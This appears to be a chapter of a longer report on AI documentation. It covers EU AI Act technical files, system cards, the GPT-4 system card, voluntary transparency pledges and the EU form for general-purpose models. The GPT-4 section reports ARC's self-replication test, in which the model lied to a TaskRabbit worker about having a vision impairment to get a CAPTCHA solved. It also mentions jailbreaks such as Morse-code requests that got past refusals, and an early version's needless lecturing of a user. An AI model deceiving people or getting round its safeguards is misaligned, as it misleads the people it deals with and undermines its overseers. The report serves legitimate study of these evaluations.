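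Siskin's accuracy figures would also depend on who decided which applicants were suitable. If those judgments came from recruiters' past decisions, a high score would mean only that the tool's results matched those decisions, including any prejudice in them. Measuring accuracy for each ethnic group is even harder because CVs seldom state ethnicity. The Act allows providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

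### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and most of Annex IV survived the negotiations. The first version already included the word "datasheets" and the passage on accuracy for groups. Lawmakers added a ninth point to the original eight, requiring justification of the performance metrics. They also added the user interface, the expected quality of the output and a separate item on cybersecurity measures. They narrowed the duty to record changes from every change to only relevant ones.

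The proposal gave small companies no concessions on the content of the file. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act Technical Documentation* quotes an intermediate draft that would have let them submit "equivalent documentation" if the authority approved. The final law replaced this with a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, extended the option to small mid-caps. These are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Siskin's maker could therefore use the form but would still have to cover every element of Annex IV.

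### How existing formats compared with the draft

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, examined whether companies could use existing formats to meet the new duties. In *Documenting high-risk AI*, Hupont, Micheli and colleagues (2023) identified 20 pieces of information that a provider would have to document under the draft Act's rules on technical documentation and on information for users. They checked six widely used formats against this list: model cards, FactSheets, Datasheets for Datasets, the Dataset Nutrition Label, a framework for dataset accountability, and a system for classifying AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

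FactSheets covered the most, followed by model cards and the OECD system, according to the summary by Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues. Most of the formats covered data well, but the three designed for datasets lacked the necessary technical information about the AI system. The broad coverage of FactSheets is unsurprising, because IBM had based them on a declaration from the same product-safety tradition as the Act. But the comparison measured only which subjects each format includes, not how suppliers fill it in, and a FactSheet in which the supplier answers "Proprietary" throughout would not satisfy an inspector.

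A much broader follow-up study, *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023), collected 2,237 papers that either cited six influential proposals or were cited by them. Screening these papers yielded 36 distinct documentation formats. Half covered only data, 14 covered both data and models, and four covered only models. Few described a complete AI system. The intended readers included AI developers for 32 formats but regulators for only 12, and none of the formats focused explicitly on legal compliance. Because the search began with academic papers, it would have missed documents that companies used internally or wrote for product-safety inspectors.

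Golpayegani and colleagues also found that the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies did not include a standard for documenting data, models or AI systems, and that the bodies had not planned one. Companies had only Annex IV itself, which describes most items in general terms. When researchers tried to turn it into a list of specific entries, Hupont and colleagues identified 20, while an earlier analysis by Golpayegani and others identified 50. The studies differed in scope and detail, but a company starting its file would have faced the same uncertainty about how much to write.

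### Templates for the file

Researchers at companies including Volkswagen and the fashion retailer Zalando tried to fill these gaps with free templates for data, models and applications, matched to the Act's requirements (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025, *TechOps*). The application template refers to the other two, so a team does not have to describe the same dataset in several places. Each version of a document stays fixed after completion. An inspector could therefore see what the provider knew about Siskin when the system rejected a particular applicant, even if the provider had since retrained it.

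The researchers completed each template for a real case. The first was a dataset of skin tones that an online retailer had compiled to test whether its clothing-size software worked equally well for everyone. The document shows that most people in the dataset had light skin, so software that relies on it might work less well for others. The second was a model that extracts a customer's silhouette from photos. Its performance was similar across genders and skin tones but varied measurably by body shape. Even for the body shapes with the largest errors, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person using a tape measure. Small errors can still grow in the rest of a product, so the developer of the sizing software should also test the whole system. The third was a system that monitors construction sites for danger, the only one of the three cases that the researchers described as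 high-risk.

Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers. Eight worried about duplicated information, and seven thought the templates could overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. The interviews suggested that developers would mainly record what their tools generated automatically as they wrote code. Such tools could supply the test results and version numbers for an Annex IV file, but not the company's reasons for its design choices. The participants included two academic lawyers but no regulators, so the interviews don't show whether an authority would accept the templates.

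In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) expanded the model card and used a language model to compare the completed card with the AI Act and four other policies. The comparison took under two minutes and cost about $3. Twelve practitioners needed 28 minutes on average to fill in the card. The tool's ratings of possible violations correlated moderately well with those of experts (0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Such a check could help a small company find obvious omissions, but it depends entirely on the developer's description and would not reveal that the description was wrong.

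### Who sees the file

The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. Notified bodies examine the files for certain other systems, including many medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer of such a device compiles one file that covers both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

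National authorities can demand the file, as can bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies. All of them must keep it confidential. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The model card format includes no comparable penalty for misleading content. An employer that buys Siskin receives the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Neither the employer nor a rejected applicant has a right to the whole file.

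The provider must keep the file available for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state decides how authorities can still obtain it if the company goes bankrupt or closes. In AESIA's promotion example, the start-up deposits the access details for its backup copy with a notary for the full ten years.

### The postponement

The duties for hiring tools and other systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties largely because the harmonised standards were late. The Act exempts most systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If Siskin's maker releases it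 in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, it may never have to produce a file.

No provider has yet had to produce a file under Article 11. It is not known how long a typical file will be, whether suppliers of general-purpose models will share enough information for their customers to complete it, or how often authorities will ask to see one. It is also unclear whether an authority would accept accuracy figures broken down only for men and women, or also require figures by age, ethnicity and combinations of these. The Spanish pilot could not settle such questions because the participants assessed their own systems without a notified body. Even after December 2027, the files will remain confidential, so outsiders will probably learn about their quality mainly from enforcement decisions and court cases.

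## System cards and voluntary reporting pledges, 2022 to 2024

While EU lawmakers negotiated the AI Act, AI companies began to publish a new kind of document, the system card. Meta introduced the name in February 2022 for an explanation of how a whole product works. OpenAI then used it for risk reports on its image generator DALL·E 2 (2022) and its language model GPT-4 (2023). These reports mostly describe safety tests and safeguards. In 2023, leading US developers promised the White House that they would publish similar reports, and the G7 governments asked developers elsewhere to do the same.

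### Meta's explanations of whole products

A model card describes one model, but many models work together to fill an Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of models that recognize what is in a picture, which one system uses to flag harmful posts and another uses to choose posts to recommend. The consequences of a model's mistake therefore depend on the system using it, and a model card does not describe that system.

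*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposed a card that opens with the system's purpose, authors and version, and a diagram of its parts. Readers could click on a model in the diagram to open its model card, or see how well other parts of the system, such as human reviewers, perform. They could also follow a sample input through the system step by step, then change it and see how the result changed. The paper's example is an imaginary ranking system that processes a post's text, images and video in separate components before computing a final rank.

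Meta's first real card explained how Instagram orders new posts from the accounts a person follows. Meta published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram in June (Meta, 2023). IBM had written its FactSheets for software developers, but Meta hoped ordinary users would understand its cards too.

Such cards are hard to keep accurate. Procope and colleagues had to produce them largely by hand, and engineers often retrain or replace the models inside a product. Meta also tests new features on some users, so a card may not match what a particular reader sees. Too much detail could help people manipulate the system, and the researchers suggested giving different readers different levels of access. They left fairness and robustness for later work, so the system card did not show whether the feed served all groups equally well, though the linked model cards might.

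### How OpenAI used the name

OpenAI titled its DALL·E 2 system card "Risks and Limitations". A press article reposted by the AI Incident Database welcomed a change in OpenAI's approach since GPT-3, an earlier language model that commercial customers were already using while scholars were still looking for bias in it. The article also quoted OpenAI's admission in the system card that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology.

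OpenAI still disclosed some information about its training data at that point. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* states that the model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and explains how OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual ones.

Meta and OpenAI both wanted to document more than the model. Meta described the parts of the system that produce a result, while OpenAI concentrated on the parts that prevent harm, such as usage rules, access limits and monitoring for abuse. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers OpenAI's next image generator, lists safeguards outside the image model. For example, ChatGPT refuses to write prompts for some kinds of image, and separate programs check the prompts that users enter.

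Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalizing the system card and note that developers still have no standard for its content or structure. Anthropic uses the name much as OpenAI does. Google publishes comparable information in "model cards" and separate safety documents, and Microsoft in "Transparency Notes". Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, used "system card" differently, applying it to AI that helps governments make decisions. A reader therefore cannot infer much about a document from its name. OpenAI still publishes system cards, including one for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026.

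### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page technical report, of which the system card took up 60 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The original model card was meant to fill one or two. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company examined 12 areas of risk:

| Risk area | Examples of what OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false or nonsensical statements) | GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding them in general answers, and 29 points higher when it had to rely on a supplied text. |
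| Harmful content | An early version gave advice on self-harm and on planning attacks. |
| Bias and unequal service | Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. |
| Disinformation | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. |
| Weapons | It saved testers hours of research in some cases, but its answers were often vague or wrong. |
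| Privacy | Combined with outside data, it could help someone identify a private individual. |
| Cybersecurity | It explained flaws in short programs and drafted phishing emails, but was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws. |
| Risky emergent behaviour, such as seeking power | Early versions could not copy themselves and gather resources on their own. |
| Interactions with other systems | With search and ordering tools, it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. |
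| Economic impacts | It could affect even jobs that require years of training, such as legal services. |
| Acceleration of the AI race | Forecasters predicted that delaying the release by six more months would reduce it. |
| Overreliance | Users may stop checking a model that is usually right, and its cautious tone may make them trust it more. |

The entry on acceleration is unusual for a company document because it includes advice to delay GPT-4 further, which OpenAI did not follow. The company released the model after six months of safety work.

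### Red teaming and the outside testers

Much of the evidence came from red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and eventually worked with more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions and later ones that had some of the safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to test and fix next.

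The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took. This comparison is more useful than testing whether GPT-4 can provide dangerous information, since much of that information is already public. But the experts did not assess how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this purpose. The tester who looked for alternatives to the leukaemia drug ordered one of the chemicals that GPT-4 had found. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognized the buyer as a researcher or made a mistake.

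OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts affected the results. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience, so they probably looked hardest for the risks that worry academics and AI companies.

The card describes the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, in more detail than that of any other outside organization. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then looked at whether this program, with a little money and a rented server, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down.

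The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

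ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at the overall task of replicating by themselves. However, it did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and it could not give the model extra training for the task. OpenAI disclosed both limits and wrote that a reliable judgement would require further experiments. Readers who remember only the headline finding, that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this, might not realize that ARC tested a weaker model than the one on sale.

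### Before and after safety training

OpenAI compared the version of GPT-4 it launched with an early version that was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards. Between the two versions, people wrote example answers and ranked GPT-4's outputs, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answer they preferred. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to classify each answer, under a written set of rules, as a proper refusal, an evasive one, a harmful answer or a safe one. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

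The card shows the effect in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Asked about making a dangerous chemical at home, the early version gave instructions and the launch version refused. Training also corrected some needless refusals. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version lectured a user who wanted cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about smoking and then suggested duty-free shops. In some pairs, the launch version still failed. For example, it wrote a program that rated people's attractiveness by gender and race, although it added a warning. OpenAI said it picked the examples to illustrate particular problems, so they do not show how often each kind of answer occurs.

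The card's best-known figures compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. When given snippets of text to continue, GPT-4 produced toxic language 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These differences reflect both a new model and new safety training, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

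TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, gives a closer before-and-after measure. OpenAI's work on hallucinations raised accuracy from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. But GPT-4's confidence in an answer had generally matched its chance of being right, and fine-tuning made this match much weaker. This matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

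OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and "brittle in some cases". It had designed and tested them mostly in English and from a US point of view. The card includes examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and identifies one of the most effective methods. OpenAI also revised the card after launch. In the later version, it thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for discovering that GPT-4 sometimes accepted Morse code requests for DALL·E 3 images that it refused in English.

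### What OpenAI withheld

The technical report gives much less detail about how OpenAI made GPT-4. It identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

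OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, some trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, and published charts showing how accurate the predictions were. The charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell from them how much any of the models used.

OpenAI did disclose some overlap between GPT-4's training data and the tests used to evaluate it. Some exam questions had appeared in the data, so the company ran each exam with and without them and reported the lower score. It also disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 partly on practice problems from a mathematics test, and that it had dropped another test because the training data accidentally included parts of it. These disclosures help readers interpret the scores but reveal little about the rest of the data.

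### What changed from the model card

The 2019 model card format had no dedicated place for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and covered safeguards only briefly. These two subjects fill most of the GPT-4 system card. The change makes sense because a developer can list a smile detector's suitable and unsuitable uses in a few lines, but nobody could do this for GPT-4, which can draft a legal letter or a phishing email. Readers therefore need to know what harm people could do with the model and what the company does to prevent it.

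Training data received much less space than the 2019 model card format called for. For GPT-4, OpenAI omitted even the basic details that the format called for when data was proprietary.

Reporting of results by group also shrank. The card has examples of biased answers, but no error rates for women and men or for people of different ages. The nearest equivalent is in the technical report, for which OpenAI machine-translated a multiple-choice test into other languages. In 24 of 26 languages, GPT-4 did better than the best earlier models had done in English. This result is useful to speakers of Welsh or Swahili, but the test did not measure whether GPT-4 would treat two job applicants differently because of their names.

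Group comparisons are harder for a chatbot than for a smile detector, because the user's group is often unknown and many questions have no single correct answer. OpenAI could still have compared groups by varying the identity terms in otherwise identical prompts, much as the testers of the 2019 toxicity program did. The company advised careful evaluation across groups before anyone used GPT-4 to allocate jobs or other opportunities. It banned some high-risk uses, such as decisions in law enforcement and migration, but left much of the testing for other uses to its customers.

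OpenAI said it had focused on safety problems to encourage more work on measuring and reducing them. Its argument for secrecy also had some substance, because a full account of how to build GPT-4 would have helped competitors catch up, and the system card warns that competition could lead companies to lower their safety standards. OpenAI promised to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

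Critics answered that the companies' own warnings strengthened the case for disclosure. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies often call such information proprietary or dangerous, but this does not cancel out the "enormous risks" they openly acknowledge. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists practical uses for the missing information. Details about training data help people trace the causes of bias and settle copyright disputes, and compute figures show what it costs to build a leading model.

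The safety argument is much stronger for some items than others. Details of the architecture and training method could help someone build a similar model, but a breakdown of the training data by language seems unlikely to. OpenAI gave the same two reasons for withholding everything, so readers could not tell which items it considered dangerous and which merely valuable to competitors. It did disclose what it was omitting, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as an example for other developers, who often leave an item out without mentioning it.

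### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, the most capable ones. In the sixth of the eight commitments, the companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release of such a model. Under the first commitment, these "transparency reports" would also disclose the companies' red-teaming and safety procedures.

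The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists four things that a report should include: safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI had covered all four for GPT-4 in March 2023, so at least one of the companies was promising to continue something it already did. The companies did not promise to disclose training data, compute or architecture, and the text mentions fairness and bias but does not require results by group.

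The promise was also limited to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the day. This exempted existing models and any new model that only equalled them. The text did not explain how to measure overall power, set a deadline for reports or give anyone the job of checking them. Companies could withhold test results on dangerous capabilities if they judged that publishing them would be irresponsible.

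Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined in September under a second text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Bommasani and colleagues note that it applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model, rather than the industry's best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders might never have had to publish a report. Both groups intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

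### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 governments reused much of this wording in October 2023. Their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for developers. The third is to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all significant new releases. The table shows the two lists side by side.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
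|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | "safety evaluations conducted", including for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them | evaluations of safety, security and societal risks, "as well as risks to human rights" |
| Abilities and limits | "significant limitations in performance" that affect suitable uses | the same, plus the model's "capacities" |
| Effects on society | "societal risks such as fairness and bias" | also discrimination and threats to privacy |
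| Attempts to make the model fail | "results of adversarial testing" | "results of red-teaming" |

The G7 went further in two respects. It asked developers to keep their reports up to date, whereas the White House text mentions only reports on new releases. It also asked for reports clear enough for users to interpret a model's output and use it properly, a standard that a 60-page safety document might not meet. The code calls for robust technical documentation to support the reports but does not list what it should contain. It mentions training-data transparency only as one of several measures companies could take to manage data quality and protect personal data.

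The code is voluntary, and in early 2024 no company had formally signed up to it. The governments promised to develop ways to monitor compliance. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a standard questionnaire, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first round produced 25 reports. Early respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. These reports describe how an organization manages risk in general, so they do not replace a report on a particular model.

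### Lessons from social media

The White House and the G7 both used the term "transparency report", which was already familiar from social media. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton studied how social media transparency reports had worked and proposed a version for foundation models, which roughly correspond to the EU's "general-purpose AI models".

In 2010 Google published an early transparency report on governments' requests to remove content or hand over users' data. The practice spread quickly after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Six companies published reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. Campaign groups helped by ranking companies and suggesting better formats. But the reports remained voluntary in most places, and new reporting by the major platforms fell steeply after 2021. X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating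 its transparency website.

The EU's Digital Services Act then required large platforms to publish reports and specified much of their content, including the number of content moderators for each language. X had to disclose that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Italian, Dutch and Polish. A company free to choose its own statistics would have had little reason to publish these.

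Bommasani and colleagues derived six principles from this history. Good social media reports already followed three by putting the information in one place, arranging it under predictable headings and giving enough context for readers to understand it. The other three were generally missing: someone other than the company should decide what a report contains, all companies should report the same items in the same form, and companies should explain how they calculated each figure.

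AI test scores can mislead when they are reported without the test conditions. When Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, it sampled 32 step-by-step answers to each question from Gemini. The GPT-4 score came from a simpler method that used five worked examples. Readers who saw only the two scores would have thought the models were tested under equal conditions.

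A developer can easily report how many violations of its rules it has detected, but a low number may mean either that users behave well or that the developer misses most violations. The researchers suggested that developers estimate the total by checking a random sample of interactions by hand, as some social media companies do with posts.

### The proposed reports and existing policies

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a report with 100 items, taken from the 2023 transparency index. The items cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. Model cards and datasheets mostly use open questions, which developers answer in different ways and at different lengths. Bommasani and colleagues preferred narrower questions that would make companies easier to compare. A developer that refused to answer a question would leave the item in the report and, if possible,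 explain the refusal. Developers would publish reports periodically so that they could include facts unknown at release, such as how many people use the model.

To show what a report might look like, the researchers collected the best existing disclosures from nine developers. They found an example for 82 of the 100 items. For the other 18, including several on working conditions and on how people use the models, no major developer had disclosed enough.

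"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" checks how many of its 100 transparency indicators six government policies would require, as they stood on 1 February 2024. Two of the six were not yet law on that date: the EU AI Act and a US policy that was only a bill.

| Policy | Resources used | Model | Use and effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
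| G7 code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's voluntary code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The average is about 14 items per policy, although the paper's text gives 10. Only 43 of the 100 items appeared in any of the policies. Five of the six policies required developers to describe a model's limitations and the measures they had taken against risk, but none covered the people who label and prepare training data. The White House and G7 pledges required nothing about how a developer had built its model, so a company could fulfil either and still withhold everything OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4.

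The AI Act required the most items, including 12 found in no other policy, such as energy use and the length of the development period. Its total combines information for the public, other companies and authorities, and the US executive order required developers to inform only the government, so a high total does not mean that the public would learn more.

The count also depends on the researchers' list. It omits some things that policies did require, such as the incident database in Canada's code, and it gives equal weight to a model's licence and to tests of whether the model could cause serious harm. Even so, it shows that most of the policies were vague. They typically called for descriptions of risks and limitations, whereas the proposed reports would also include evidence, such as test results. Few policies specified how precise a figure had to be or how a developer should run a test.

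Bommasani and colleagues argued that one detailed report could serve several governments at once and save companies work. They did not estimate what it would cost to produce, although social media companies had found their reports expensive. They also did not settle who would verify the answers. They had noted the same weakness in social media reporting, where companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) compiled developers' disclosures into the first such reports, which the companies confirmed before publication. It described them as "rudimentary" versions of the reports that companies had promised to publish.

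## EU documents for general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

Reporting on general-purpose models was voluntary until August 2025, when the EU made it a legal duty. Developers wrote model cards and system cards for publication, but the files the law requires are mostly confidential.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by use, with hiring tools, for example, counted as high-risk but not spam filters. It had no rules for language models because they have no single use. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments suggested applying some of the high-risk rules to "general purpose AI systems" and leaving the details to the Commission.

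The European Parliament's version of June 2023 went further, giving providers of "foundation models" their own duties, such as reducing foreseeable risks, vetting training data and writing technical documentation for the companies that build on their models.

Model cards nearly became part of the law in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models, partly because they feared for European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which every developer would have to produce a model card but industry practice would determine its contents. Their examples included the number of parameters, intended uses, limitations, and the results of bias studies and red teaming. Developers would have faced no penalties at first.

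Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the compromise of December 2023 created two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of models that pose systemic risk also have safety duties. The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in that tier. The three governments lost the argument over binding rules, but the model card they proposed would have included limitations and bias studies, which the final list of required documentation for the lower tier does not mention.

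### Article 53 and its annexes

Article 53 of the AI Act requires two documents for different readers. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file for authorities, and Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive.

| Subject | Annex XI, Section 1 (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable systems, usage policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
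| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs | Type and format | Type, format and maximum size |
| Building the model into a product | Technical means required | The same, plus software versions and how the model works with outside hardware and software |
| Design and training | Methods, main choices, reasons and assumptions | No |
| Data | Type, origin, processing, amount, main characteristics, selection, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, origin and processing |
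| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluations and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its red teaming, any fine-tuning, and how the software components around the model fit together. The safety tests that make up much of most system cards are therefore explicitly required only for models with systemic risk.

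The requirements for other models are less clear. Article 53 defines the technical documentation as including the results of the model's evaluation, yet Section 1 of Annex XI has no item for results. The article also requires documentation that enables downstream providers to gain a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII lists neither. Both annexes are minimum lists, so an authority could argue that a file with every listed item is still incomplete.

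The exemption for free and open-source models with published weights covers both documents but does not apply to models with systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires special permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that people can examine an open model for themselves, which is only partly true, because published weights do not show how the developer chose the training data or how much compute training used.

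A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Suppose Siskin, the imaginary hiring tool, runs on Heron, the imaginary language model that took 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Siskin's maker trained Heron further for 300 hours on eight chips. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, this took about 9 × 10^21 operations, less than half a percent of Heron's total, so the company remains a downstream provider. If it had exceeded the threshold, it would have had to document only its own changes.

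### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes do not specify how long or how precise the answers should be. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap with a form. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the proposal for transparency reports with 100 items, was vice-chair of the group responsible for the form. Its narrow questions resemble the ones he and his colleagues had recommended, but they had wanted the answers published.

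Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), signatories must record all the information listed on the form but may use their own layout. The form has eight groups of entries, and columns on the right show which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers.

| Group and entry | Recommended words | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
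|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General information:** provider, model name, release dates, any earlier models it is based on | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that a copy is authentic | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Model properties:** architecture | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | – | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
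| **Distribution and licences:** channels and licence | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate version |
| Other available assets, such as code or data | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Use:** acceptable use policy | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems the model is or is not suitable for | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration, hardware, software | 100 each | No | No | Yes |
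| **Training process:** stages and methods | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main choices | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Data:** types and sources (tick boxes) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | – | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and other processing | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
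| Checks for unsuitable sources | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks for bias in the data | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Computational resources:** training time | – | Days and chip-days | Range | No |
| Training compute | – | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the provider measured compute | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Energy:** energy used in training | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider measured energy | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
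| Compute for a sample task after training, and how measured | – | Yes | Yes | No |

The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, including about 1,100 for downstream providers. This is far longer than the typical card on Hugging Face and far shorter than the 60-page GPT-4 system card. Some answers can be very brief. The recommended length for architecture is 20 words, which allows little more detail than OpenAI gave when it described GPT-4 as a Transformer.

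In the group on use, the provider may describe either intended or restricted uses. The 2019 model card had places for both. Siskin's maker would want both, since Heron's provider might list "data analysis" as an intended use without mentioning that it had never considered ranking job applicants.

The data group has more entries than any other. The longest, on unsuitable sources, covers illegal content, images of child sexual abuse, intimate pictures published without consent, and personal data that the provider has no right to process. The entry on bias concerns only the training data. A provider could complete it by describing a filter for insulting text in 200 words, without testing whether the finished model treats people differently. Siskin's maker would not receive the bias entry.

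The form is also less precise than the annexes about the number of parameters. Both annexes require the number, but under the form, national authorities and downstream providers receive only a range, such as 15 to 50 billion.

### Who learns the training compute

The level of detail differs by column. For training compute, Heron's provider would write "2.0 × 10^24 operations" for the AI Office and "10^24" for national authorities, while Siskin's maker would receive no figure.

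The AI Office needs the extra precision to apply the threshold for systemic risk. An order of magnitude such as 10^25 could describe a model just over the threshold or one trained with several times as much compute. National authorities mostly supervise products like Siskin, for which the exact figure matters less.

With precise figures, the AI Office can also check whether a provider's answers fit together. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. If Heron has 30 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 11 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

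6 × (3.0 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 operations

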